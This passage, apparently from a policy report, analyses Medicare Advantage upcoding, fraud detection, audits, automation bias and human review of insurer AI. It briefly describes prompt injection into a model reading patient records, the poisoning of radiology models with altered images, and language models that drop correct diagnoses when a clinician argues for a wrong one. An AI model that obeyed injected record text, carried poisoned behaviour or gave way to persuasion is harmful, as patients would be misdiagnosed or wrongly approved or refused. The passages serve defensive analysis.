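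Kaur and colleagues also simulated Medicare Advantage. They generated 5,000 members from health conditions reported in a national survey, where a diagnosis earned nobody any money. They then raised the frequency of certain diagnoses to match the differences earlier research had found between Medicare Advantage and traditional Medicare. Of the 115 condition categories in Medicare's formula, 30 appeared in the simulated population. The best design kept 20, and one that kept 25 did almost as well. After manipulation, the design with 25 had about 40% less error than one that kept all 30 and only shrank the rates. It also beat a published proposal to drop the ten groups of diagnoses that contribute most to heavy coding, even though it kept all six of those groups that appeared in the simulation.

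The 40% depends on favourable conditions. The simulated insurers respond exactly as the method assumes, and they all have the same costs, which the regulator knows. The proposal to drop ten groups wasn't designed for those insurers. The simulation also takes Medicare's published rates as the true cost of each condition, so it can't test whether those rates are right. The simulation is still a good argument against dropping a diagnosis only because insurers abuse it.

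### How Medicare changed its formula

Medicare has used both tools. Between 2024 and 2026, it phased in V28, a new version of its risk-adjustment formula. According to AAFP, CMS reviewed the conditions that Medicare Advantage plans coded more often than traditional Medicare did and removed more than 2,000 codes. According to a guide by the insurer Humana, the number of codes that affect payment fell from 9,797 to 7,770. Malnutrition and angina were among the conditions that stopped affecting payment.

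CMS also made some payment rates equal. It now pays the same for diabetes with complications as for diabetes without them, so an insurer gains nothing by adding a complication code to a diabetic member's record. But an insurer whose diabetic members really do have damaged kidneys also gets nothing extra for that code. Insurers can still increase their payments by adding diabetes to the record of a member who had no diabetes code.

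Adding a single diagnosis can raise a Medicare Advantage plan's payment for a patient by nearly $2,000 a year. KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026) gives the example of a 73-year-old man with diabetes and heart failure, in a plan that receives $12,000 a year for an average member. The plan gets $10,943 for him, or $12,911 if it searches his chart and adds morbid obesity. He may well be morbidly obese, but in traditional Medicare his doctor would have had less reason to record it.

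The new formula, V28, halved the amount by which Medicare Advantage scores exceeded those in traditional Medicare, from 18% to 9%. Johnson (2026), an analyst at MedPAC, calculated these figures in *Medicare Advantage coding intensity during the first year of the V28 risk* by comparing 2024 scores under both formulas, adjusting for age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and whether people lived in an institution. For the ten conditions that had contributed most to the gap, the removed codes accounted for 30% of the difference in coding. The other 70% remains, mostly in diabetes, heart failure, chronic lung disease and morbid obesity, which a formula for predicting medical costs could hardly leave out.

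Insurers that had coded most heavily generally lost most. For those more than 25% above traditional Medicare under the old formula, the measured gap shrank by 23.3 percentage points. One exception matters for honest insurers, because those that had coded only 0 to 5% above traditional Medicare lost 7.9 points, more than the 5.5 points lost by those at 10 to 15%. The light coders' scores therefore fell below those of comparable people in traditional Medicare, even before the 5.9% cut. Healthcare Dive reports that several MedPAC commissioners worried about such plans, which are typically small and regional.

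KFF cites an analysis of the first two years, which found that insurers passed 17% to 24% of the expected fall in payments on to members by reducing benefits or raising members' costs, and absorbed the rest.

MedPAC now projects that coding will leave 2026 risk scores about 10% above those of similar people in traditional Medicare. After the 5.9% cut, the remaining gap is about 4%, which MedPAC values at $22 billion. (KFF attributes a $28 billion estimate to MedPAC, but the commission's own chapter gives $22 billion.) The commission's estimate for 2025 was $40 billion. It attributes much of the decrease to V28, along with newer data in which scores grew more slowly. The $22 billion includes accurate but unusually thorough coding as well as fraud, and MedPAC says it often cannot separate the causes with the available data.

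Insurers dispute even the lower figure. AHIP's *CMS Effectively Rebuts MedPAC Estimates on Coding Intensity in Medicare* (2025) argues that CMS rejected MedPAC's earlier estimate by keeping the cut at the legal minimum. This is weak evidence, because CMS has never gone above the minimum, whatever the estimates were. Buck's *MedPAC* (2026), a memorandum for the Better Medicare Alliance, which lobbies for Medicare Advantage, cites an analysis by CMS leaders that put the excess at only 1.5 to 2%. KFF explains that the two figures are compatible, because the CMS analysis estimated what V28 would have done in 2022 and coding intensity has risen since.

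HLC, a coalition of health care companies, makes a better objection, that the method MedPAC adopted in 2024 doubled the estimated effect of coding. Johnson concedes that this method attributes to coding any difference left after the demographic adjustment. If Medicare Advantage members are sicker than other people of the same age and sex, the estimate is too high. However, 43 diagnosis codes account for three quarters of the difference in the ten conditions Johnson examined, and the effect of general ill health would probably not be concentrated in so few codes.

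The formula may need to change again as insurers adapt to V28. CMS proposed an updated version for 2027 but postponed it after Better Medicare Alliance (2026) objected that the changes would make payments inadequate and volatile. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Will See Higher Payments as CMS Backs Off* (2026) reports that CMS estimates average payments per member will rise by nearly 5%, about double the increase in its first proposal.

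### Checking where an entry came from

CMS did go ahead with another change for 2027, which leaves the payment rates alone but limits which diagnoses count, based on where they came from. Insurers search members' charts, sometimes with AI, and submit diagnoses that no doctor put on a claim. CMS will ignore a diagnosis from such a search unless the insurer links it to a visit or the member has just switched from another insurer. The rule relies on provenance, a record of who made an entry, when, and on what basis.

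CMS expects the rule to lower payments by 1.5%, but KFF doubts they will fall that much. In 2022, only a third of the diagnoses that insurers added through chart searches lacked a link to a visit, and V28 has since removed many of those. Insurers can also put more effort into finding visits to link the rest to. Brookings' *Comments on the 2027 Medicare Part C and D Advance Notice* also weighs the compliance costs and notes that a larger across-the-board cut might reduce overpayment without them. However, that cut would again fall on insurers that never searched a chart.

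Finlayson and colleagues suggested fingerprinting data at the moment of capture. For an image, the fingerprint is a hash, a kind of checksum that changes if anyone alters a single pixel. A dermatologist's camera could send the hash to the insurer as it takes the picture. When the picture arrives with a claim, the insurer recomputes the hash and compares the two. The attack on the mole classifier would fail this check because it changes the image's pixels.

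Many legitimate photographs would also fail a hash check, because clinics routinely crop, compress or rotate them, and each of these edits changes the hash. The insurer would have to ask for the original file or accept a signed log of every change. Clinics would need new cameras, and hospitals' hundreds of separate record systems would have to pass the hashes along unchanged.

Even a perfect system of fingerprints would accept an authentic picture chosen for its effect, such as the worst-looking of a dermatologist's five photographs of a mole. The insurer could learn about the other four by requiring the camera to register every picture, but the dermatologist could first use her own phone to find the angle that makes the mole look worst. Diagnosis codes are even harder to verify, because no device captures a diagnosis the way a camera captures a picture. A log can show when a physician entered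 "alcohol dependence", but not whether the patient has it.

Identity checks have a similar limit. *The Emerging Risk of AI-Enabled Healthcare Fraud* (Amador Medina, Gong and colleagues, 2026) proposes that health care copy banks, which verify the customer, the merchant and each transaction. American health insurance cards often carry no digital information. Chips in payment cards cut counterfeit fraud by 76% within three years at shops that could read them, although fraudsters moved to purchases that don't require a physical card. Such checks should stop clinics that exist only on paper and bills under stolen names, but they would not stop a real doctor from exaggerating a real patient's illness. They could also shut out patients without smartphones unless clinics kept a simple alternative.

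Someone inside a hospital can also corrupt the examples a model learns from. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, reviewed 41 security studies and concluded that 100 to 500 altered examples can be enough to corrupt a model, however large the training set is. In their hypothetical case, 250 images among a million teach a radiology model to miss early lung cancers in certain groups of patients. A technician who added those images as part of her job would give them valid fingerprints, so a provenance log would not stop her, but it would help investigators find the rest of her images once they suspected one. Abtahi and colleagues propose running several different models and investigating the cases on which they disagree. They describe this defence as unvalidated and estimate that hospitals would often need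 6 to 12 months to notice an attack.

### Training models to resist

A developer can instead train the model to withstand hostile inputs. In adversarial training, the developer alters each training image to fool the model, much as Finlayson and colleagues altered the mole picture, and adjusts the model until it classifies the altered version correctly. In 2019, all known defences made models less accurate on ordinary images. The loss has since become smaller, at least on everyday photographs. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that classified about 94% of a standard set of small photographs correctly, compared with about 99% for the best ordinary models. Under attack, its accuracy fell to about 74%, whereas an ordinary model's can fall to almost zero.

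Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. If a share p of the images are attacks, the robust model loses 5 points of accuracy on the unmanipulated images and gains 74 points on the attacks. It makes fewer mistakes overall only if 0.74p is larger than 0.05(1 − p), or when p is above about 6%. The numbers may differ for medical images, and some mistakes matter more than others. Still, nobody has documented such an attack on a working medical system for gain, so a hospital that adopted the robust model today would probably cause more misdiagnoses than it prevented. An insurer that pays claims automatically based on an image has a better case for the robust model, because a model that anyone can fool will attract fraud.

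Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change the developer trained on, usually a tiny shift in each pixel. Billing codes have no equivalent, because changing one character can turn one disease into another.

Language models need a different defence because they receive their instructions and the patient's record as one stream of text, so a sentence in the record can work as an instruction. Developers can mark the record as untrusted and tell the model to obey only the system's own rules, but in the MPIB tests such an instruction made one model's severe errors more frequent. In a stricter design, a model reads the record and may only fill in a fixed form, with fields such as the drug, the dose and the weeks of physiotherapy. An ordinary program then applies the insurer's rule to the form. An injected sentence such as "approve this request" has no effect, because the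 form has no field for it.

An attacker could still get the model to enter six weeks of physiotherapy instead of none, or could write the false number in the note, where it is ordinary data. The design also discards a physician's honest explanation of why her patient is unusual, unless the form has a field for the explanation and a person reads it.

### Audits and penalties

If data protection can't detect a false diagnosis, someone has to read the chart, and payers can afford to read only a few. The penalty for a false claim that is caught then has to make up for those that nobody checks. Let g be what a provider gains from a false claim and q the chance that the payer catches it (q here is unrelated to clinicians' accuracy). With probability 1 − q, the provider keeps g. Otherwise she repays g and pays a penalty P. Her expected profit is (1 − q)g − qP, so the claim is unprofitable only if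 P exceeds g(1 − q)/q. For a gain of $3,000 and a 5% chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed $57,000, on top of repayment.

American law does not penalize a single claim by that much. Under the False Claims Act, triple damages on $3,000 are $9,000, of which $3,000 is repayment. The Act also imposes a penalty for each violation, which brings the provider's loss beyond repayment to between $20,308 and $34,619. The table shows the penalty needed to deter a $3,000 gain at several detection rates, and the largest gain that the Act deters at its lowest and highest penalties.

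| Chance of detection | Penalty needed for a $3,000 gain | Largest gain deterred, lowest penalty | Largest gain deterred, highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $297,000 | $150 | $300 |
| 5% | $57,000 | $840 | $1,680 |
| 10% | $27,000 | $2,040 | $4,090 |
| 20% | $12,000 | $7,150 | $14,310 |
| One in three | $6,000 | Any | Any |

At a 5% chance of detection, the Act's penalties are harsh enough to deter upcoding an office visit but not adding KFF's diagnosis, which would be worth nearly $2,000 a year if it were false. Those are the penalties a court could impose, but the Justice Department usually drops the penalty for each violation when it settles. If a provider settles for twice the loss, P equals g, and only a better than even chance of detection would deter her. Kaiser's affiliates paid a little over half of what they had allegedly gained. If the allegations were true, even certain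 detection would have left them ahead, though the government may have settled for so little because it doubted that it could prove them.

A random audit designed to measure manipulation is therefore a poor deterrent. Reading 1,000 charts out of 100,000 gives a 1% chance of detection, and no court will impose the $297,000 penalty needed to deter manipulation of a $3,000 claim. Audits deter more when a detector chooses the charts. The detector in the earlier example flagged 6,700 claims and caught 90% of the manipulated ones. If the payer read every flagged chart, a penalty of just over $333 would be enough. If it read 6,700 charts chosen at random instead, the penalty would have to be about $41,800. But the detector won't keep catching 90%. Amador Medina and colleagues warn that fraudsters probe detection systems and adapt to them, so the payer also needs some random audits to find out what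 its detector has begun to miss.

The payer could also use an audited sample to estimate how much a provider overcharged across all its claims, and demand that amount back. Suppose a large hospital files 100,000 claims and auditors find that 20 of a random 1,000 are false, each overcharging by $3,000. Applying that 2% rate to all the claims would recover $6 million and remove most of the profit without any extra penalty. But the true amount could be between about $3.3 million and $8.7 million, so a fair rule would claim only the lower figure. The method also works badly for small practices, whose samples would be too small.

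In all of these calculations, q is the chance of catching a false claim, which is lower than the chance of auditing it. An auditor reading a chart will notice a bill for surgery that the notes don't mention, but probably not a symptom that the physician invented and wrote down carefully. If auditors recognise half of the false entries, the payer has to audit 10% of claims to reach a q of 5%.

High penalties also frighten honest providers, because auditors make mistakes. Suppose a practice files 1,000 honest claims a year, each for $3,000. If the payer audits 5% of them and wrongly judges 2% of those audited to be false, the practice can expect about one wrong finding a year, which would cost it $60,000 at the deterrent penalty. Many practices would respond by leaving out true diagnoses that might be hard to defend. The False Claims Act partly protects them, since it does not punish honest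 mistakes. A payer that audits more often can deter the same fraud with smaller penalties, so each mistake does less damage, but more providers then have to spend time finding charts.

Stricter audits can also push providers into other ways of protecting their income. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response*, built a simulated hospital whose teams can exaggerate codes (upcoding), choose easier patients, delay treatment, vary their effort and ration resources. When audits made upcoding unprofitable, the selection of easier patients more than doubled. The researchers then used a language model to search for better rules, and it found a set that eliminated upcoding and halved the number of patients turned away. But the search could also adjust some of the formulas for how the simulated providers behave, which no regulator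 can do, so this result is less encouraging than it sounds. The shift towards easier patients is more believable because it requires only that providers care about money and have more than one way to get it. Auditors should therefore also monitor which patients a hospital admits.

### Cutting or checking every claim

Audits are slow, and hospitals' software can add codes faster than anyone can read charts. TechTarget's *AI arms race leading to prior auth problems, reimbursement cuts* draws on a meeting of health system, insurer and technology executives at the Peterson Health Technology Institute to describe how insurers have reacted. Some use AI to find high-complexity codes for office visits that seem inconsistent with the notes and lower them automatically, which is called downcoding. Some compare a doctor's codes with those of peers who treat similar patients, or pay less across the board.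 The institute cautions that these practices vary and that few people have documented them well, so nobody knows how many correct codes insurers have lowered.

An across-the-board cut punishes the wrong clinics. For example, two clinics do the same work and bill $100 each. One buys coding software and starts billing $110 for the same patients. To keep its total spending at $200, the insurer cuts both bills by 4.8%. The clinic with the software now receives about $105, while the other receives about $95 despite having changed nothing. The second clinic's sensible response is to buy the software too. TechTarget reports that the institute also worries that providers without AI tools may lose the most.

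Downcoding individual claims is better targeted, at least if the insurer's program actually reads the notes. Comparing doctors with their peers is riskier, because a doctor who gets her colleagues' hardest cases will look like an upcoder unless the comparison adjusts for how sick her patients are. That adjustment relies on the same codes that are in dispute. Providers also object that the insurer corrects bills without asking them. If an insurer takes $40 from a bill and a dispute costs the clinic $50 in staff time, the clinic will let even a wrong correction stand. The insurer then sees few disputes and may conclude that its program is accurate.

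Amador Medina and colleagues would go further in principle and treat each claim as fraudulent until proven valid. They borrow this idea from banks, which call it "zero trust". Their detailed design is milder. Automatic checks would test whether each claim fits the provider's contract and is medically plausible, and only claims above a set risk score would get closer scrutiny.

Providers object to proving every claim mostly because of the time it would take. Amador Medina and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the American Medical Association in which physicians completed 40 prior authorization requests a week. These took them and their staff about 13 hours, or 20 minutes per request. More than a quarter of the physicians said that such reviews had led to serious harm to a patient. If each of 100,000 claims needed 20 minutes of proof, providers would spend about 33,000 hours. If 2% of the claims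 were manipulated, that would be almost 17 hours for each one caught, even if all of them were caught. That might be worth it for claims overstated by $3,000, but not for office visits upcoded by $50.

The authors therefore want a person to review any decision that would interrupt a patient's care, and they want patients to owe nothing while the insurer and provider argue. They also suggest exempting providers with good records from the extra checks, as Texas does for prior authorization with its "gold card" law. An exemption saves the most time for the doctors who deserve it, but a dishonest doctor could follow the rules just long enough to qualify. Insurers should keep auditing a few of the exempt providers' charts at random.

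## Giving clinicians a way to override automated decisions

A payer that checks more requests will also wrongly refuse more of them. The physician can then accept the refusal, contest it openly, or change the record to get around it. If contesting takes weeks and rarely works, changing the record becomes more tempting. Some evidence suggests that physicians respond this way, though it is old and based on hypothetical patients.

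When researchers described an insurer's restriction on medically necessary care to physicians, 77% said they would appeal, 12% would accept it and 11% would misrepresent the facts. Their answers depended most on the severity of the illness, but also on the length of the appeal and its chance of success. Slightly more physicians chose to misrepresent the facts as appeals became more cumbersome, most clearly for a patient with severe angina. A later analysis of Wynia and colleagues' survey similarly found that the hassle of insurers' reviews contributed indirectly to manipulation.

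The public seems to reason similarly. Alexander, Werner and colleagues (2003) surveyed prospective jurors and found that 27% thought physicians had too little time to appeal. Half of that 27% approved of deceiving the insurer.

Neither survey measured what anyone did with a real patient. They support the claim that deception becomes more acceptable when the honest route is slow, but they don't show that a fast honest route would end it. A physician who has found that "lumbago" gets prescriptions approved may keep typing it because it is quicker than any form. A good override would plausibly reduce covert workarounds, but a payer that introduces one should check whether it does.

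"Override" covers two different situations. A clinician who gets diagnostic advice from software can reject it and act on her own judgment. But when an insurer refuses a clinician's request, she can only ask it to reconsider, and the insurer's own reviewer makes the final decision unless the case reaches an outside appeal. Most experiments have studied the first situation, while most of the laws concern the second.

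### Rejecting diagnostic advice

A clinician can err by rejecting good advice or by following bad advice, which is automation bias if she would have judged better alone. Many experiments measure only the second error. In one trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians could choose to consult ChatGPT about invented patients. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that all 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and that about 70% consulted the tool. Physicians offered suggestions containing deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those offered error-free suggestions. So neither the training nor the freedom to ignore the tool was enough to protect them.

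The most dramatic figures come from an older mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion* describes. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI suggested the right category, but only 19.8% when it suggested the wrong one. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The AI was simulated. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, to win the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Because these errors were planned, the experiment shows how badly radiologists can be misled but not how often this happens.

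Agreement with a wrong suggestion also isn't always the suggestion's fault. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family physicians interview simulated patients by voice. The software produced diagnoses in every consultation but showed them in only some. When its leading suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it agreed with it 55.8% of the time, but physicians who couldn't see it made the same mistake 38.8% of the time. At most, then, the display accounts for the difference of 17 points, and even that was not statistically significant (P = 0.09). With the software's help, physicians listed the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations, up from 62.3%. (The company that makes the tool is among the authors' affiliations.)

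*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors. Its 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases, either without help or with advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. The table shows how often their diagnosis matched GPT-4's. The ranges depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was right.

| Format of the advice | Matched when GPT-4 was right | Matched when GPT-4 was wrong |
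|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranked list did worst in both columns, although it most resembles how physicians are taught to think. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from considering a sixth possibility. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no help. The researchers attribute this to radiologists spotting errors better, but the table supports that only in comparison with the ranked list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning rejected wrong advice about as often as those who saw a bare diagnosis. The reasoning seems mainly to have stopped them from rejecting correct advice. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it wrote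 out its reasoning (80% against 75%), and the advantage of showing radiologists the reasoning was no longer significant in cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong.

The same people may be prone both to following wrong advice and to keeping a wrong diagnosis when the advice is right. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, medical students made both errors most often, followed by the least experienced physicians. Telling such people to trust the software less would probably reduce the first error but increase the second.

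AI feedback can improve diagnosis on average even if it is sometimes wrong. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found that people reading X-rays gained 13.4 points of accuracy when the AI was right and lost 4.8 when it was wrong. If those effects held in practice, the feedback would help on balance as long as it was right more than 26% of the time, since 4.8 / (13.4 + 4.8) = 0.26. Students gained 13.0 points from right feedback and lost 9.6 from wrong feedback, so they would need an AI that was right more than 42% of the time. Most products on sale presumably exceed both thresholds. But even when accuracy improves on average, a patient can be harmed if the radiographer sees a cancer and the software then changes her mind.

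### When overriding helps

Whether overrides improve decisions depends on which is better at the case in question, the clinician or the software. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so the radiologists would have done better on average by always following its advice. An experiment on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, found the opposite.

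*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) first tested an AI system's recommendations for fluids and blood-pressure drugs on the records of 6,928 patients. The recommendations looked better than the original clinicians' treatment, but the advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case. The study then gave 228 critical care physicians up to six complex cases each, after five experts had scored every possible treatment. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose an optimal one 56.3% of the time. They would have done so only 31.8% of the time if they had always followed the recommendation.

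Some of these physicians seem to have adjusted the advice instead of obeying or ignoring it. Overall, the physicians chose the exact treatment recommended in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% when unaided. In another 33.2% they chose a neighbouring treatment, such as the same drug dose with a little less fluid, and in the remaining 40% they chose a treatment further from the recommendation. When the advice was poor, the neighbouring treatments were optimal far more often than those further away. Several physicians wrote that the recommendation had made them think harder about the patient.

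This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the AI helped. Unaided physicians chose optimally 47.1% of the time, and the difference from 56.3% was not statistically significant (P = 0.077). The researchers had expected two formats, a list of options to consider and a list of options to avoid, to protect physicians' independence, but neither did better than no advice.

A warning can help clinicians decide which advice to reject. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians saw ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases, and three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw a general accuracy figure and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other physicians (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light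 works only if the three models don't share ChatGPT's mistakes.

### Why a falling override rate proves little

A hospital can't tell from a falling override rate whether its clinicians are making better decisions, because the rate combines good and bad rejections of the software's advice. If the software is right in a share a of cases, and clinicians reject a share r of its right advice and a share w of its wrong advice, the override rate is ar + (1 − a)w. Better decisions require r to fall or w to rise, and the override rate alone can't show which of them changed.

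Suppose clinicians override 30 of every 100 recommendations a program makes, and that 20 of those 30 recommendations were right and 10 were wrong. The override rate would fall to 10% if clinicians stopped overriding the right ones, but it would also fall, to 20%, if they instead stopped overriding the wrong ones, which would make their decisions worse.

The rate can also fall without anyone getting better at judging the advice. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with the help of an AI that was right 75% of the time. The AI assessed each car separately from its photographs and its specifications. Showing people that the two assessments agreed made them follow the advice more, although in this experiment agreement said nothing about whether the advice was right. Car buyers aren't clinicians, of course, but a hospital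 could easily add a similar display to a diagnostic tool and take the fall in overrides for a success. In the sepsis experiment, physicians who saw a list of options departed from the advice less often than those who saw one recommendation, and their decisions were, if anything, worse. (A list is also easier to agree with, because it contains more treatments.)

Some reported override rates don't measure clinicians' decisions. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025) reports that its method cut the override rate from over 87% to 33%, but no clinician accepted or rejected a diagnosis in the study. A formula counted a diagnosis as overridden if its score fell below a threshold, and the researchers adjusted the thresholds until the rate came down. The score also included how closely the AI's diagnosis resembled the one already in the patient's record,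 which a physician still making the diagnosis doesn't have.

To learn whether overrides are improving, a hospital has to review a random sample of cases in which clinicians followed the automated advice as well as cases in which they didn't, because reviewing only the overrides would miss wrong advice that clinicians accepted.

### Clinicians' reasons can steer the software

Clinicians usually give a reason when they override an automated decision, and software increasingly reads it. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested how seeing a clinician's reasoning first affects a language model's own, using 61 published cases and 21 configurations of eight models. Each model first diagnosed the case alone. It then received the same case with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and an instruction to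 analyse the case independently. In the expert version, the list included the correct diagnosis. In the misleading version, the researchers removed it and replaced the next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might propose.

With expert notes, all 21 models improved, including the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average. With misleading notes, they included it 5.4 points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 14 of them. GPT-4o's rate fell 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely fell. The two averages aren't quite comparable, because a model could gain from the expert notes simply by copying the list in them. The researchers also wrote the clinicians' notes for these cases, so the experiment doesn't show how often real notes mislead a model.

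The models also repeated dangerous suggestions. Physicians had rated how much harm each misleading next step could do. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal ones at least once in 20 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro, at its higher reasoning setting, repeated 11%. A clinician who reads her own bad idea in the model's supposedly independent plan may take it as confirmation.

In a further test, the clinician argued with the model, and models that were easy to correct were often also easy to mislead. GPT-4o always changed a wrong diagnosis when the clinician argued for the right one, but it also changed a right diagnosis 97% of the time when she argued for a plausible wrong one. GPT-5 with reasoning switched on changed a right diagnosis only 6 to 7% of the time, but it corrected a wrong one only about 27% of the time.

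Lopez and colleagues studied diagnosis, but an insurer that used a language model to decide physicians' override requests would probably face the same choice between a model that is easily swayed and one that rarely changes its output. The first would approve any well-argued request, making the override another way to manipulate the algorithm, while the second would reject requests from physicians who were right. Both risks are good reasons to have a person review override requests.

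Adding a sentence in which the clinician admitted she wasn't confident restored most of the lost accuracy and kept the benefit of expert notes. This is useful at the bedside, where the physician wants the right answer, but a physician seeking an insurer's approval has a reason to sound certain.

The order in which clinicians and models share their opinions also matters. Lopez and colleagues recommend asking a compliant model for its view before telling it the clinician's. But Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians became more deferential when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own judgment. A hospital can avoid both problems by having the clinician and the model each record an opinion before either sees the other's. This takes longer and may reduce accuracy, since Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which early suggestions helped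 physicians most.

### Contesting a payer's decision

A physician can't ignore an insurer's software, but she can ask to speak to the insurer's doctor or file an appeal. According to KFF's tally of official data, Medicare Advantage insurers decided nearly 50 million prior authorization requests in 2023 and refused 3.2 million (6.4%) in full or in part. Patients and physicians appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and insurers reversed 81.7% of those. In 2024 the share refused rose to 7.7%, while the appeal and reversal rates hardly changed.

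Of every 1,000 refusals in 2023, about 117 led to an appeal and about 96 to a reversal. If the 883 refusals that nobody appealed were all sound, fewer than one refusal in ten was wrong, but if they resembled the appealed ones, the share would be about 82%. Even a reversal doesn't always mean that the first decision was wrong, because physicians often add documents on appeal that they had left out of the request.

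A random sample gives a better estimate. In 2022 the inspector general of the federal health department published a review of 250 refusals by large Medicare Advantage insurers, all from one week in June 2019. In 13% of them, the request met Medicare's coverage rules. This is the closest thing to an official measurement of how often a refusal is wrong, but the data are seven years old and don't separate decisions that involved software from those that didn't.

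Appeals also correct errors unevenly. The Roosevelt Institute's *The Full Costs of Our Health Insurance Maze* reports that many patients don't know they can appeal and that less affluent patients are less likely to. Sicker patients and Black and Hispanic patients on Medicaid were less likely to win. If an insurer retrained its software on successful appeals, the corrections would therefore come mostly from its wealthier members.

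The best-known lawsuit over such software concerns nH Predict, a tool from a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer. It estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation unit after leaving hospital, by comparing the patient with earlier ones. The estates of two patients sued in November 2023. They alleged that UnitedHealth used the estimate to cut off payment against the advice of patients' own doctors, and pressed staff to keep stays close to it. They also alleged that only about 0.2% of members appealed, and that more than 90% of the appealed refusals were reversed. UnitedHealth replied that the tool is a guide for planning care and that physicians make the coverage decisions.

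Even if both of the plaintiffs' figures are right, 90% isn't the tool's error rate, for the same reason that 82% isn't the error rate of Medicare Advantage as a whole. A Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The increase is consistent with the plaintiffs' account, but the insurer also changed other parts of its review process in those years.

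In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because Medicare law displaced them, but allowed the breach of contract claims to continue. UnitedHealth had told members in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. A court could decide whether the company kept that promise without deciding whether any patient needed more care. The judge did not decide whether the allegations are true.

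Traditional Medicare, which used to require prior authorization for very few services, began a pilot called WISeR in January 2026. It covers six states and a short list of services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes for wounds and some nerve stimulators. Private companies use AI to screen the requests, but only a licensed clinician can refuse one. A provider whose request is refused can resubmit it any number of times, or treat the patient anyway and appeal if Medicare refuses the claim.

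The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, which gives them a reason to refuse. CMS adjusts the payment for quality, and it could make that adjustment more effective by having independent clinicians review a random sample of refusals. A company would then lose money for wrongful refusals even if the patients never appealed.

### What the law requires of human review

Since 2024, stricter federal rules have required Medicare Advantage plans to decide whether care is necessary from the individual patient's history, her physician's recommendations and her clinical notes. Before a plan refuses care as unnecessary, a physician or another professional with relevant expertise has to review the decision. CMS says a plan may use an algorithm to assist, but can't end a nursing home stay only because software predicted that the patient would be ready to leave. If the patient appeals, a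 different physician has to look at the case, and if the plan still refuses, it has to send the file to an independent reviewer.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies similar principles to insurers that the state regulates. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity; only a licensed physician or another professional competent in the clinical question may do so. The software must also use information about the patient's own circumstances, not just data about groups. Later state laws vary in strictness. Texas prohibits insurers from using automated systems to make any part of an adverse decision, but allows them for administrative work and fraud detection. Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to personally review each denial based on medical necessity and to exercise independent judgment.

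Many patients fall outside these state laws. The Medicare statute overrides state rules for Medicare Advantage plans, except those on licensing and solvency. Another federal law, ERISA, largely keeps states from regulating employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves. These employers cover most American workers with job-based insurance. Two patients in Los Angeles with the same disease and the same refusal from their health plans can therefore have different rights to a human reviewer.

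Federal politicians have also tried to block state AI laws in general. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on enforcing them. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The order can't overturn a state law by itself; that would take an act of Congress or a court ruling.

A more basic objection to human review of refusals is that the software still determines which requests a person reviews. California's law allows software to approve requests without a person and pass the rest to a reviewer. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients make equally sound requests, but the software passes on 100 from the first group and 300 from the second. If reviewers wrongly refuse 5% of the requests they see, the first group will have 5 wrong refusals and the second will have 15, even though a qualified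 person made every refusal, as the law requires.

The reviewer also knows that the software has flagged the request as doubtful, and the diagnostic experiments suggest that this could influence her. Insurers could reduce that influence by mixing in some requests that the software would have approved, without telling her which they are. If other reviewers refuse far more of those same requests when they are marked as doubtful, the mark is influencing decisions.

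### An illustrative calculation

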